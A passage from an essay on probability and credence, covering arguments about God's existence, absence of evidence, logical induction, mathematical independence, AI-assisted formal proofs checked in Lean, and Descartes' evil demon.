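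Draper's target is "omni-theism", the claim that an eternal, non-physical, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect being created the world. He compares it with source physicalism, the view that the physical world came first and produced all minds. The opposite view, source idealism, is that the mental world came first and produced the physical one. He gives these two views equal priors because they are about equally specific and simple. Omni-theism is a version of source idealism that adds that there was a single mind, with unlimited power and knowledge and perfect morals, so omni-theism's prior should be many times lower than either of theirs.

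Suppose omni-theism gets a fiftieth of the credence in source idealism, and the total evidence doesn't favour either omni-theism or source physicalism over the other. Source physicalism is then fifty times as probable as omni-theism. They can't both be true, so omni-theism has a credence of at most 1/51, or about 2%. This holds even if source physicalism is improbable, because the limit depends only on the ratio.

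The premise about the evidence is hard to establish. Draper allows that consciousness is more likely if God exists. But he argues that people who cite it tend to leave out the more specific fact that conscious states depend heavily on the brain, and that this dependence is more likely if source physicalism is true. Many believers would weigh the evidence differently.

One can also question the figure of fifty. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that unlimited power is simpler than any particular limited amount. If he is right, omni-theism should get a larger share of the credence in source idealism than its specificity suggests. Its prior still cannot be higher than that of source idealism, which it entails, but the claim that it is "many times lower" needs more support than a count of omni-theism's details.

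Agnostics can reply that the argument concerns too narrow a God. Robin Le Poidevin defines theism as the claim that some being is the ultimate, intentional cause of the universe and the ultimate source of love and moral knowledge. He argues that nobody can show whether this claim or its denial is more specific, so we have no firm basis for giving either a higher prior. He and Draper could both be right, because a very low probability for an all-powerful, morally perfect creator is compatible with a middling probability for some creator.

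An agnostic can also accept the low credence but deny that it makes disbelief reasonable. Suppose a million people each hold one lottery ticket and exactly one will win. Each player has a credence of 0.999999 that he or she will lose. If that is enough for belief, an observer may believe of each player that he or she will lose, although she knows that somebody will win. Some philosophers conclude that high credence alone does not justify belief. On their view, an agnostic may think omni-theism very improbable and still not believe that it is false. Others think there is nothing wrong with holding many beliefs while expecting one of them to be mistaken. Whichever side is right, an agnostic who makes this reply has given up the claim that her credence should be near 1/2.

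### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Failing to find something counts strongly against its existence only if the search would probably have found it. If a search never gives a false alarm and has probability d of finding a thing that exists, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1 − d for existence against non-existence.

If you search every cupboard in a kitchen, you might have a 95% chance of finding any teapot there. Finding none would then multiply the odds that there is one by 0.05, which lowers a credence of 1/2 to below 5%. An unsuccessful glance from the doorway, with a 30% chance of spotting a teapot, lowers it only to 41%. Telescopes have no chance of detecting Russell's teapot, so their empty images are no evidence against it.

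Many weak searches that find nothing can together be strong evidence that a thing is absent. If a hundred independent searches each had a 5% chance of finding it were it present, and all failed, the combined likelihood ratio for presence against absence is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. A hundred searches of the same cupboard are not independent, and they provide little evidence about the rest of the kitchen.

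The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same restriction to the argument that a lack of good reasons to believe in God is itself a reason to disbelieve. We have no good evidence of intelligent life in distant galaxies, but we would expect none even if such life existed. The argument therefore works only against a God who would probably have given people convincing evidence.

Sometimes nobody can say what a claim predicts. In *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, Climenhaga considers believers who say we have no idea how probable the world's evils would be if God existed. He supposes that our credence in theism was 0.9 before we considered the evils, and that the evils have a probability of 0.1 if there is no God. If their probability given God is 1/1,000, our credence in theism falls to 9/109, about 8%. If that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, our credence could be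 anything from 0 to about 98.9%. Further evidence can move the upper end, but the lower end stays at 0. He concludes that these believers should be agnostics.

A believer could avoid this by assigning credences to the possible values of the unknown probability. If she spreads them evenly from 0 to 1, the evils have an average probability of 1/2 given God, and theism ends up with a probability of about 97.8%. But she can then no longer claim to have no idea what the unknown probability is, and she relies on the same even spreading that gave two answers for Sue's journey.

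### Knowing the chance and knowing nothing

In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Norton thinks no prior can represent complete ignorance. He writes that probabilities span "belief and disbelief, not belief and ignorance". A low credence in a claim forces a high one in its negation, so no number can represent having no opinion about either. The philosopher Peter Kung makes a related point with an unfamiliar card game. At first you give the outcomes equal credences because you know nothing about the game. Later you learn the rules and find that the odds are equal. You now have a reason for your credences that you lacked before, but the numbers haven't changed.

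Someone can give the same probability to a single outcome in two cases but different probabilities to other outcomes. Suppose a woman knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about the bias of another, so she spreads her credence evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss of either coin, but she gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the other.

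After ten heads in a row, her credence in another head is still 1/2 for the coin she is certain is fair. For the other coin, ten heads had a prior probability of 1/11 and eleven heads 1/12, so her credence in another head is now 1/12 divided by 1/11, or 11/12. Laplace used this rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. The difference between these results reflects the weight of evidence behind each initial 1/2, meaning the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. A credence with little evidence behind it tends to be easier to move.

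This answers Kung's example better than it answers Norton. The even spread is itself an opinion, since it assigns a credence of exactly 0.1 to the coin's chance of heads being above 0.9. Somebody equally ignorant could instead spread her credence evenly over the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven tosses. After seeing ten heads, her credence in heads on the eleventh toss would still be 1/2. On his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If every combination of black and white is equally probable, the chance that the other 900 are all black is about one in 10²⁷¹.

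The rules of probability do not determine which of these starting points to use. Norton recalls that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap first gave equal probabilities to all complete descriptions of a set of objects, found that this made learning from experience impossible, and changed the probabilities. Huemer justifies spreading probability over the possible chances by saying that a coin's chance of landing heads explains the sequence of tosses, so probabilities should be assigned to the chances first. His argument requires chances to be more than summaries of what happens, which some philosophers deny.

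Smithson objects that it also assumes a stable chance. He adds the hypothesis that the chance was stable until now and is 0 from now on. The ten heads are equally probable on both hypotheses, so they cannot favour either. A third hypothesis, "anything else", can be taken to make the tosses independent, with an even chance of heads. If each of the three starts with a credence of 1/3, the credence in another head after ten heads is about 0.46.

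That result depends on giving a drop at exactly this moment as much credence as no drop. If a drop is equally likely to come just before each of the next 10,000 tosses, the credence that it comes just before the eleventh is at most 1 in 10,000, and the answer is again very close to 11/12. A sceptic can still refuse to spread her credence evenly over the moments without breaking the rules of probability.

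### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers represent ignorance with a range of credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, a person's state of belief is a set of probability functions, each of which she updates on the evidence. The highest and lowest probabilities these functions give a claim summarise her opinion of it, but leave out some of the information in the set.

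Suppose someone's credence in the teapot ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 widens that range to about 0.09 to 0.99. A second piece of equally strong evidence raises the lower end to about 0.99 too, and with enough evidence, the width of the original range makes almost no difference.

Bas van Fraassen proposed that an agnostic about a claim has a range of credences with a lower limit of 0. *Vague Probabilities vs. Pascal's Wager* explains Hájek's objection that such an agnostic can never come to believe the claim, because updating leaves a credence of 0 at 0. Excluding only 0 itself doesn't help, because however strong the evidence is, some credences in the range started so low that they remain negligible. Only evidence that would be impossible if the claim were false can remove the problem. An open-minded agnostic therefore needs a lower limit above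 0, and once she has chosen one she is no longer completely ignorant.

A range of probabilities can still show how rough a guess is. The teapot's probability of a few in a million came from a guess about secret cargo, and another reasonable person might have guessed a hundred times more or less. *The bayesian who knew too much* (Benétreau-Dupin 2015) considers sets of credences as a reply to Norton's complaint that Bayesians confuse neutral evidence with evidence against a claim. However, a range doesn't settle whether to take a bet whose price lies inside it.

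### Suspending judgement

A person suspends judgement if she has considered a claim and neither believes nor disbelieves it. Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* that suspending judgement is an attitude in itself, and more than a lack of belief. Someone who has never heard of a claim also neither believes nor disbelieves it, but she has not suspended judgement about it.

Evolving Thoughts' *on the suspension of belief and disbelief* describes Friedman's rejection of the idea that suspending judgement is the same as having a middling credence, say between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose you have no evidence on twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions and give 1/2 to each answer. You may surely suspend judgement about each question. It seems that you may also suspend judgement about whether all twenty answers are "yes", since you have learned nothing more, but your credence that they all are should be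 about one in a million.

Friedman goes further and argues that suspending judgement may be permissible even when the right credence is 0. Del Rio, in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, objects that her argument mixes two notions of rationality and two kinds of missing evidence. The objection has some force, since a person with no evidence about where a dart will land may still know that the board has infinitely many points, which is a strong reason to expect the dart to miss any particular one.

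If Friedman is right about the twenty questions, a person can suspend judgement about the teapot and also give its existence a probability of a few in a million. She should bet according to that probability, and suspending judgement means that she regards the question as open.

### The same credence with different evidence behind it

A refuted claim and an untested one can have the same very low probability. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten gives 0.001% both to the claim that vaccines cause autism and to the claim that drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies contradict the first claim. Nobody has studied the second, but it would be strange if it were true. He argues that a probability doesn't have to indicate how much research is behind it, since anyone who wants to know can ask.

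If new evidence has the same likelihood ratio for two claims with the same credence, Bayes' theorem changes both credences by the same amount, whatever the claims' history. But their history can affect the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone has a credence of about 1 in 10,000 in both the teapot and the theory that a mineral contains no iron. The theory has that credence after ten laboratories reported that their test strips had turned blue. All the strips came from one batch, and if the theory is true, that batch was almost certainly contaminated.

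| New evidence | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| White strip from the old batch, for the theory | about 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| White strip from a new batch, for the theory | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| Photograph that is 1,000 times as probable if the teapot exists | 1,000 | about 9% |

A white strip from the old batch does not support the theory. The iron in the batch should have turned the strip blue even if the mineral contains none, so the report is probably a mistake either way. A strip from a new batch avoids this shared fault, and its result affects the theory's probability exactly as the photograph affects the probability that the teapot exists.

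The same reasoning applies to vaccines and monkey blood. Suppose a new study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A positive result multiplies the odds for monkey blood by 16. If vaccines did cause autism, dozens of good studies must have missed it, most likely because of some fault they shared. A new study with the same fault would probably miss it too, so a positive result would be about equally likely whether or not the claim was true, and its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

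## Claims that mathematics refutes and claims it cannot settle

A claim about vaccines could keep a credence above 0 no matter how many studies contradict it, because the studies could all share a fault. A mathematical refutation doesn't seem to leave room for this doubt. If every step is correct, the claim can't be true, and the rules of probability require a credence of exactly 0. But somebody has to find the refutation and check its steps, and some mathematical claims have neither a refutation nor a proof.

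### Proof, refutation and independence

A proof from a set of axioms is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of logic. A sentence is provable from the axioms if some proof ends with it, refutable if some proof ends with its negation, and independent if no proof ends with either. The same sentence can be independent of one set of axioms and provable from another. Euclid's fifth postulate amounts to saying that exactly one parallel to a given line runs through any point not on it. It is independent of his other postulates, because hyperbolic geometry satisfies the others but has many parallels through each such point.

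Gödel and Cohen applied the same idea to the continuum hypothesis. Gödel showed that any universe of sets satisfying the ZFC axioms contains a universe, possibly smaller, where the axioms still hold and the hypothesis is true. Cohen invented forcing, a method for adding new real numbers to a universe of sets without breaking the axioms, and used it to add so many that the hypothesis became false. Anything provable from ZFC is true in all these universes, so ZFC proves neither the hypothesis nor its negation.

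In computer science, an undecidable problem is a family of questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. Alan Turing gave an example in 1936, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be right. One of those two programs is right about the continuum hypothesis, if it has an answer at all.

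Suppose that a computer could list some axioms that prove only truths and settle whether each program stops. It could then find the answer for any program by searching through all possible proofs, but Turing showed that no computer can answer this question for every program. So for any axioms that a computer can list and that prove only truths, some sentences of the form "this program never stops" are independent.

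### Why standard probability demands a perfect logician

The credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities in which it is true. If the axioms hold in every possibility, a sentence they refute is true in none of them, so its credence is 0 from the start, however long the refutation is and whether or not anybody has found it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, no possibility makes 1 + 1 = 2 true and "the digit is a 7" false, so the rules of probability forbid a lower credence in the second claim than in the first. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the digit is a 7 before working it out. If the digit is not a 7, she must give 7 a credence of 0. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience.

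The Dutch book argument leads to the same requirement. Suppose someone pays $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the digit is a 7, and the bookmaker has already computed that it is a 3. The ticket could not have paid, so her loss was certain in the sense the argument uses. Yet $10 was a sensible price for someone who hadn't done the calculation.

Conditionalization doesn't help a reasoner learn from a proof either, because it assumes that she already knows what follows from what. When Einstein accounted for the drift in Mercury's orbit in 1915, astronomers had known about it for decades, but they hadn't known that general relativity implied it. A perfect logician would have taken that into account as soon as anyone stated the theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

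### A market in sentences

Logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' method for a reasoner with limited time, starts with a process that slowly lists theorems. On day *n*, for example, the process might list every theorem that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove in at most *n* characters. The reasoner tries to give sensible credences to sentences before they appear on the list.

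Each day she posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and that price is her credence in it. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and she must buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to choose its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

A trader's orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence that means "my price is below 50 cents", by buying it whenever the price was below 50 cents and selling it otherwise.

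Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every way of calling sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains have no limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed one. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits her prices.

Suppose she left the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, risking 50 cents each time until the theorem appeared on the list. After that, every share would certainly be worth $1, and the trader would gain 50 cents a day without limit.

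This requirement is weaker than the ban on Dutch books. The reasoner may lose money to somebody who knows more digits of π, but a trader with a finite budget and a reasonably fast method must not be able to make unlimited profits from her. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the requirement for any such list of theorems. The smoothness rule makes this possible because it ensures that, for any trader, there are prices at which that trader chooses not to trade. The program combines more and more traders into one and sets its prices to keep the combined trader from profiting.

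### Where the prices settle

If a sentence is refutable, its price goes to 0. If the price stayed near 5 cents after the refutation appeared on the list, a trader could sell a share every day and keep the 5 cents, with no risk of having to pay out. By the same reasoning, the price of a provable sentence goes to $1.

A logical inductor's credence in a refutable claim can stay far from 0 for a long time before the refutation appears. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of π that are too remote to compute before having to assign a credence, such as the one in position 10^1,000,000. If no efficient method predicts such digits, the inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a credence of about 0.1. Once a proof settles the digit, the credence moves towards 0 or 1. About nine in ten of these sentences are refutable, and a perfect logician would give those 0 at once, but 0.1 is the right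 credence for somebody who can't yet tell which ones they are.

The price of an independent sentence settles strictly between $0 and $1. If it went to $0, a trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. She would end up with an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar. Because no refutation ever appears, every share could still be worth $1, so she would exploit the market. A similar trader prevents the price from rising to $1.

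The argument relies on a generous valuation of the trader's shares, in which Garrabrant and colleagues count what the shares could still be worth. In cash she has lost her dollar, because nobody ever proves the sentence and so the shares never pay out. Counting the possible gain is reasonable if the sentence might be true, but it is less clear what that gain amounts to if there is no fact about whether it is true.

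They also give a minimum distance from 0 and 1. Let *k* be the sentence's complexity, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that writes it out. The limiting credence lies between

**C × 2⁻ᵏ and 1 − C × 2⁻ᵏ**

where C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. Each extra bit halves the minimum distance, so a sentence 20 bits more complex than another can settle about a million times closer to 0. The bounds are only limits, and the theorem doesn't give the credence itself or the size of C.

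Sentences don't pose the problem for regularity that darts do, because they can all be put on one numbered list and each given a credence above 0. But an infinite set of axioms could still have a credence of 0 as a whole. This would happen if a reasoner gave each of the infinitely many axioms of ZFC an independent credence of 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor gives a positive credence to the whole of any consistent list of axioms that a computer can generate.

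All these guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor would still be one if every price were set to 0 on day 23, because no trader can make unlimited profit from one bad day. Cromwell's rule is stricter, because it forbids a credence of 0 in an unsettled claim on any day. There is also no useful bound on how long the prices take to become sensible, and the program is far too slow to use.

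On the other hand, a logical inductor can later raise a price that was 0 on day 23. Lindley avoided credences of 0 because conditionalizing can't raise them, but a logical inductor doesn't only conditionalize.

### If Goldbach's conjecture were independent

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 28 is 5 + 23. MathWorld's *Goldbach Conjecture* traces the problem to a June 1742 letter from Christian Goldbach to Leonhard Euler. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, according to the November 2026 update of a post by Explaining Science (2019).

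Some mathematicians have wondered whether Goldbach's conjecture might be independent of Peano arithmetic, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted there. If it is independent, it must be true, because Peano arithmetic could refute it if it were false. A counterexample would be an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Subtracting each smaller prime from that number and finding that the remainder is never prime would confirm the counterexample. The calculation might be enormous, but it would be finite, and Peano arithmetic can carry out any finite calculation.

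So somebody who learned that the conjecture was independent of Peano arithmetic should become as sure of the conjecture as she was of its independence. A middling credence would be a mistake. A logical inductor that learns only from Peano arithmetic would make something like this mistake, because its credence in an independent sentence has to settle below 1. It would do better if it learned from theorems of the stronger axioms used to prove the independence, since the conjecture would follow from those too.

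For example, Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove the sentence "Peano arithmetic never leads to a contradiction" if that sentence is true, although ZFC does prove it. A logical inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic becomes almost certain that there is no contradiction in proofs of up to a million symbols, or up to any other computable length. But its credence that there is no contradiction in proofs of any length settles below 1.

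This contrasts with the calculation about sunrises, where a lump of prior credence in "the Sun always rises" grew towards 1. If the Sun rises on each day, it always rises. But if Goldbach's conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic, one can add its negation to Peano arithmetic without contradiction. The enlarged system proves that an exception exists, but also proves that 4, 6, 8 and every other number one could write down is not the exception. A logical inductor always leaves such systems some credence. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that this is unavoidable. No computable method can become certain of every true general law of this kind while also avoiding certainty about unproved sentences and being even roughly coherent in the limit.

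The argument about Goldbach's conjecture does not carry over to the continuum hypothesis. A counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers that cannot be paired one-to-one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers. No finite calculation could establish that, because it would have to rule out infinitely many possible pairings. So we cannot conclude from the continuum hypothesis's independence of ZFC that it is true or that it is false.

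### What a credence in the continuum hypothesis means

Non-pluralists such as Gödel think the continuum hypothesis is true or false, so they can have an ordinary credence in it and count the merits of proposed new axioms as evidence. Pluralists think it has no answer, so for them it resembles "oysters are nicer than olives", and no level of credence in it is appropriate.

Someone unsure whether there is a fact of the matter might give 0.5 to there being none, 0.2 to the hypothesis and 0.3 to its negation. The last two add up to only 0.5, which is consistent with the rules of probability because she isn't certain that one of them is true.

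A logical inductor can't represent this kind of doubt, since its limiting credences in a sentence and its negation always add up to 1. These credences come from a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the axioms, each of which proves or refutes every sentence. A credence of 0.4 in the continuum hypothesis means that the completions in which it holds have 40% of the weight. It doesn't imply that one completion is the correct one, so pluralists can accept the figure too, although they wouldn't regard it as a degree of belief in a fact.

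The usual arguments for obeying the rules of probability also weaken if there is no fact about whether the hypothesis is true. Tickets on the hypothesis and on its negation would both be worthless, so a person could lose money by buying both even if her credences added up to 1. Nobody could measure how far her credences were from the truth. She can still have ordinary credences in related claims, such as that the hypothesis follows from a certain new axiom or that most mathematicians will accept that axiom by 2100.

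### Whether a proof earns exactly zero

A logical inductor treats the list of theorems as free of mistakes. People have to check proofs themselves and can make mistakes, so a refuted claim keeps some credence. By the formula of Ord and colleagues, that credence equals the chance that the refutation is flawed multiplied by the chance that the claim is true if the refutation is flawed.

In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could be 99.99% confident that 53 is prime. He argued that this would require making 10,000 independent statements of the same sort, with a fresh procedure for each, and being wrong about once. He thought people would do worse. De Blanc (2008) replied, in *Infinite Certainty*, with a conversation in which a friend agreed that 7 was prime with probability 1 and promised to pay him $100 if he ever found out otherwise. The friend made the same promise for 11,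 13, 17 and other primes, and correctly refused it for 27, 33, 39 and 49, but then made it for 51, which is 3 × 17.

The friend had nothing to gain from these promises, so they made sense only if he was certain. At a credence of 0.999, promising to pay $100 if wrong costs 10 cents on average. He also mentioned that he had been awake for a whole day, and a reader commented that it had taken him about a minute to spot the factors of 51. At the start of the conversation, the friend had said that 81,241 was very likely prime, but it equals 137 × 593.

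The anecdote shows how reliable a tired person's glance is, but much better methods exist. If 53 were not prime, it would have a prime factor below 8, so one need only divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The remainders are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A careful person who does this twice and finds 53 in a printed table of primes can reasonably be more than 99.99% confident that it is prime. Yudkowsky requires a fresh procedure for each statement, which measures how often new procedures fail, but people have used this one for centuries. Still, his argument counts against a credence of exactly 1, since even careful people sometimes copy a number wrongly.

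Long proofs are more likely to contain mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later, although the theorem is true. In 1998 Carlos Simpson correctly argued that a result Vladimir Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov about a decade earlier was false, but Voevodsky went on believing it until 2013.

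According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges at a greengrocer's. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Anyone who accepted that figure, and thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that a denser arrangement existed if the proof was flawed, should have given the refuted claim that one exists a probability of 1 in 1,000.

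### Proofs that computers check

Hales then led a project to check every step of his proof by computer. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the work at about 20 person-years. AI has since made such checking much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. AI wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

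In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November mathematicians had retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, according to mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). So almost 1% of the papers without code were retracted in about five weeks.

A computer-checked proof can still mislead, because the statement it proves may not be the one people have in mind. Buzzard gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows 0 as well as the positive whole numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A computer could certify a refutation of that version, but this would not refute Fermat's theorem. Experts usually notice such slips quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems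 with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

The checker itself may also contain a mistake. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in 2026 in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, and in other checkers. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. But every checker uses the same statement of the theorem, so running a proof through all 36 checkers on a public testing site would not reveal a misstated theorem.

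On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes. He made it with the AI system Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the next day the Lean community certified that the code proved the hypothesis as stated in Lean's mathematical library. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the library's maintainers have checked that such statements are correct translations, so a misstatement is unlikely. Someone else's 940-page proof, written by hand, appeared at about the same time, and readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. The claim that the hypothesis is false now deserves far less credence than any referee's 1%, even though nobody has read the 17 million lines.

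A proof also refutes a claim only relative to the axioms it uses. If ZFC contained a contradiction, it would prove and refute every sentence, so a refutation from ZFC would not show that a claim is false. Few mathematicians take this possibility seriously after a century of use, but they can't rule it out from within ZFC.

### A refutation anyone can check

Some refutations are short enough to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant isn't 0 at a point, the map sends different points near it to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original, which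 would mean that no two points, however far apart, end up in the same place.

In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

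**(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)**

**y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)**

**2x − 3x²y − x³z**

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The third coordinate of the output is quick to check, and for the second point it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), a post by the mathematician Terence Tao, counts about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant that have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the map's degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found the map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

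The conjecture in three dimensions was always refutable, so a perfect logician would have given it probability 0 even before anyone found the counterexample. An ordinary mathematician could reasonably have had a credence of 0.5 in June 2026 and almost 0 by the end of July. Ramos and colleagues checked the counterexample in Isabelle on the day it was announced, and others checked it in Lean. If hand calculation, Isabelle and Lean each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a false counterexample, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all three passing it would be 1 in 10¹². A mistake common to all three would have to be more basic, like the one Descartes imagined when he wondered whether he went wrong every time he added two and three.

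The rules of probability require a credence of 0 in the refuted conjecture, so giving it one in 10¹² breaks them. But only a logically omniscient person could obey those rules in all of mathematics. Someone who gives 0 to everything she believes she has refuted will sometimes do something like promise to pay $100 if 51 turns out not to be prime (it is 3 × 17), so a tiny positive credence is the more sensible mistake. However, a credence of 0 in a mathematical claim need not be permanent. De Blanc's friend had been certain that 51 was prime, but he changed his mind and agreed to pay when he learned that he had lost.

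## What the evil demon does to a refuted claim

The worry about adding two and three comes from Descartes' *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes noticed that he had believed many false things since childhood, and he wanted to rebuild the sciences on something that would last. Checking every opinion separately would have taken forever, so he looked for reasons to doubt their sources. He would set aside any opinion he found even a slight reason to doubt.

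### The doubts of the First Meditation

Descartes began with the senses, which had given him most of his opinions. They sometimes mislead people about small or distant things, but he could hardly doubt that he was sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. Then he remembered that he had often dreamt just that while lying undressed in bed, and he could find no sure way to tell waking from dreaming.

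Some things seemed certain to Descartes even if he was dreaming. A painter who invents a monster still has to use real colours, and he thought that dreams must likewise draw on simple things such as shape, size and number. The possibility that he was dreaming made physics, astronomy and medicine doubtful, but two and three make five whether one is awake or asleep.

Descartes had also long believed that an all-powerful God had created him. Such a God could have made a universe with no earth or sky while giving him exactly the experiences he was having, and could have made him go wrong whenever he added two and three or counted the sides of a square. Perhaps a good God would not allow this, but then a good God should not allow the occasional mistakes that people plainly make either. If there was no such God, Descartes reasoned, he owed his existence to something less powerful, such as chance,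 and the weaker the cause, the more probable it was that he was imperfect enough to go wrong all the time.

He had no answer to these arguments, but his old opinions kept coming back out of habit. To hold them off, he decided to suppose that a demon of great power and cunning was doing everything it could to deceive him. The sky, the earth, colours and sounds would all be illusions, and he would have no hands, eyes or blood.

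Scholars disagree about whether the demon also threatens arithmetic. Leitz (2022), in *The Genealogy of Demonology*, argues that only the deceiving God does. Descartes thought that mathematical truths depend entirely on God, and he left sums off the list of things the demon might fake. Leitz thinks Descartes modelled the demon on the demons of Thomas Aquinas and Teresa of Ávila, which could tamper only with matter and the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Epistemology* (1997) instead describes a single deceiver with supreme power and no goodness. The omission of sums from the list favours Leitz, but Descartes calls the demon supremely powerful, which doesn't fit a spirit that can only tamper with matter. On either reading, the doubt about sums doesn't depend on the demon, since a badly made mind would be enough to cause it.

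### Doubting an opinion and thinking it improbable

Just before he introduced the demon, Descartes called his old opinions "highly probable" and said it was much more reasonable to believe than to deny them. He supposed them false to counterbalance his habit of trusting them, and he thought this was safe because he was seeking knowledge, not deciding how to act.

Pierre Gassendi objected that treating everything as false looked like adopting a new prejudice. Descartes answered a similar complaint by describing someone who fears that some apples in a basket are rotten, so he tips them all out and puts back only the ones he finds sound. Tipping out an apple doesn't mean judging it rotten, and Descartes likewise meant to withhold assent from doubtful opinions, not to deny them. He kept the exercise out of daily life, writing that anyone who starved because he couldn't be certain his food was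 free of poison would rightly count as insane.

In terms of credence, Descartes was looking for opinions that deserve exactly 1. A one in a billion chance of a demon disqualifies an opinion as surely as an even chance, so he never had to ask how probable the demon was. But someone who cites the demon to show that the Moon might still be made of cheese needs to ask how probable the demon is to know how seriously to take that possibility.

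Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Credence-First Skepticism*, recommends measuring scepticism by credence rather than by whether people have knowledge. If knowledge requires certainty, it is easy to be a sceptic, since an atheist who admits he isn't certain there is no God doesn't know that there is none. If scepticism is measured by credence, someone who gives a 1% chance to being in a dream is moderately sceptical, because most people give it almost none. A person who admits that a demon might have faked the lunar rocks, but gives this one chance in a billion, is hardly a sceptic.

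### Why experience cannot change the odds

In *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, Schwarz imagines rolling two dice out of your sight. If both land on six, he puts a wax apple on his desk, and otherwise he puts a real apple there that looks the same. Before you look, your credence that the apple is wax should be 1/36. You would see the same thing either way, so looking has a likelihood ratio of 1 and your credence should stay at 1/36.

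The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji applies this reasoning to experience as a whole, comparing the hypothesis that we live in the natural world with the hypothesis that we are brains in vats, receiving artificial signals that imitate it. Schupbach (2018), reviewing Shogenji's book *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism*, explains that sceptics design such hypotheses to give every possible experience the same probability as the natural world does. The odds therefore never change, as with rest and motion in Newton's absolute space. Someone who starts out thinking the natural world is a million times as probable as a demon who copies it perfectly should still think so at the end of her life.

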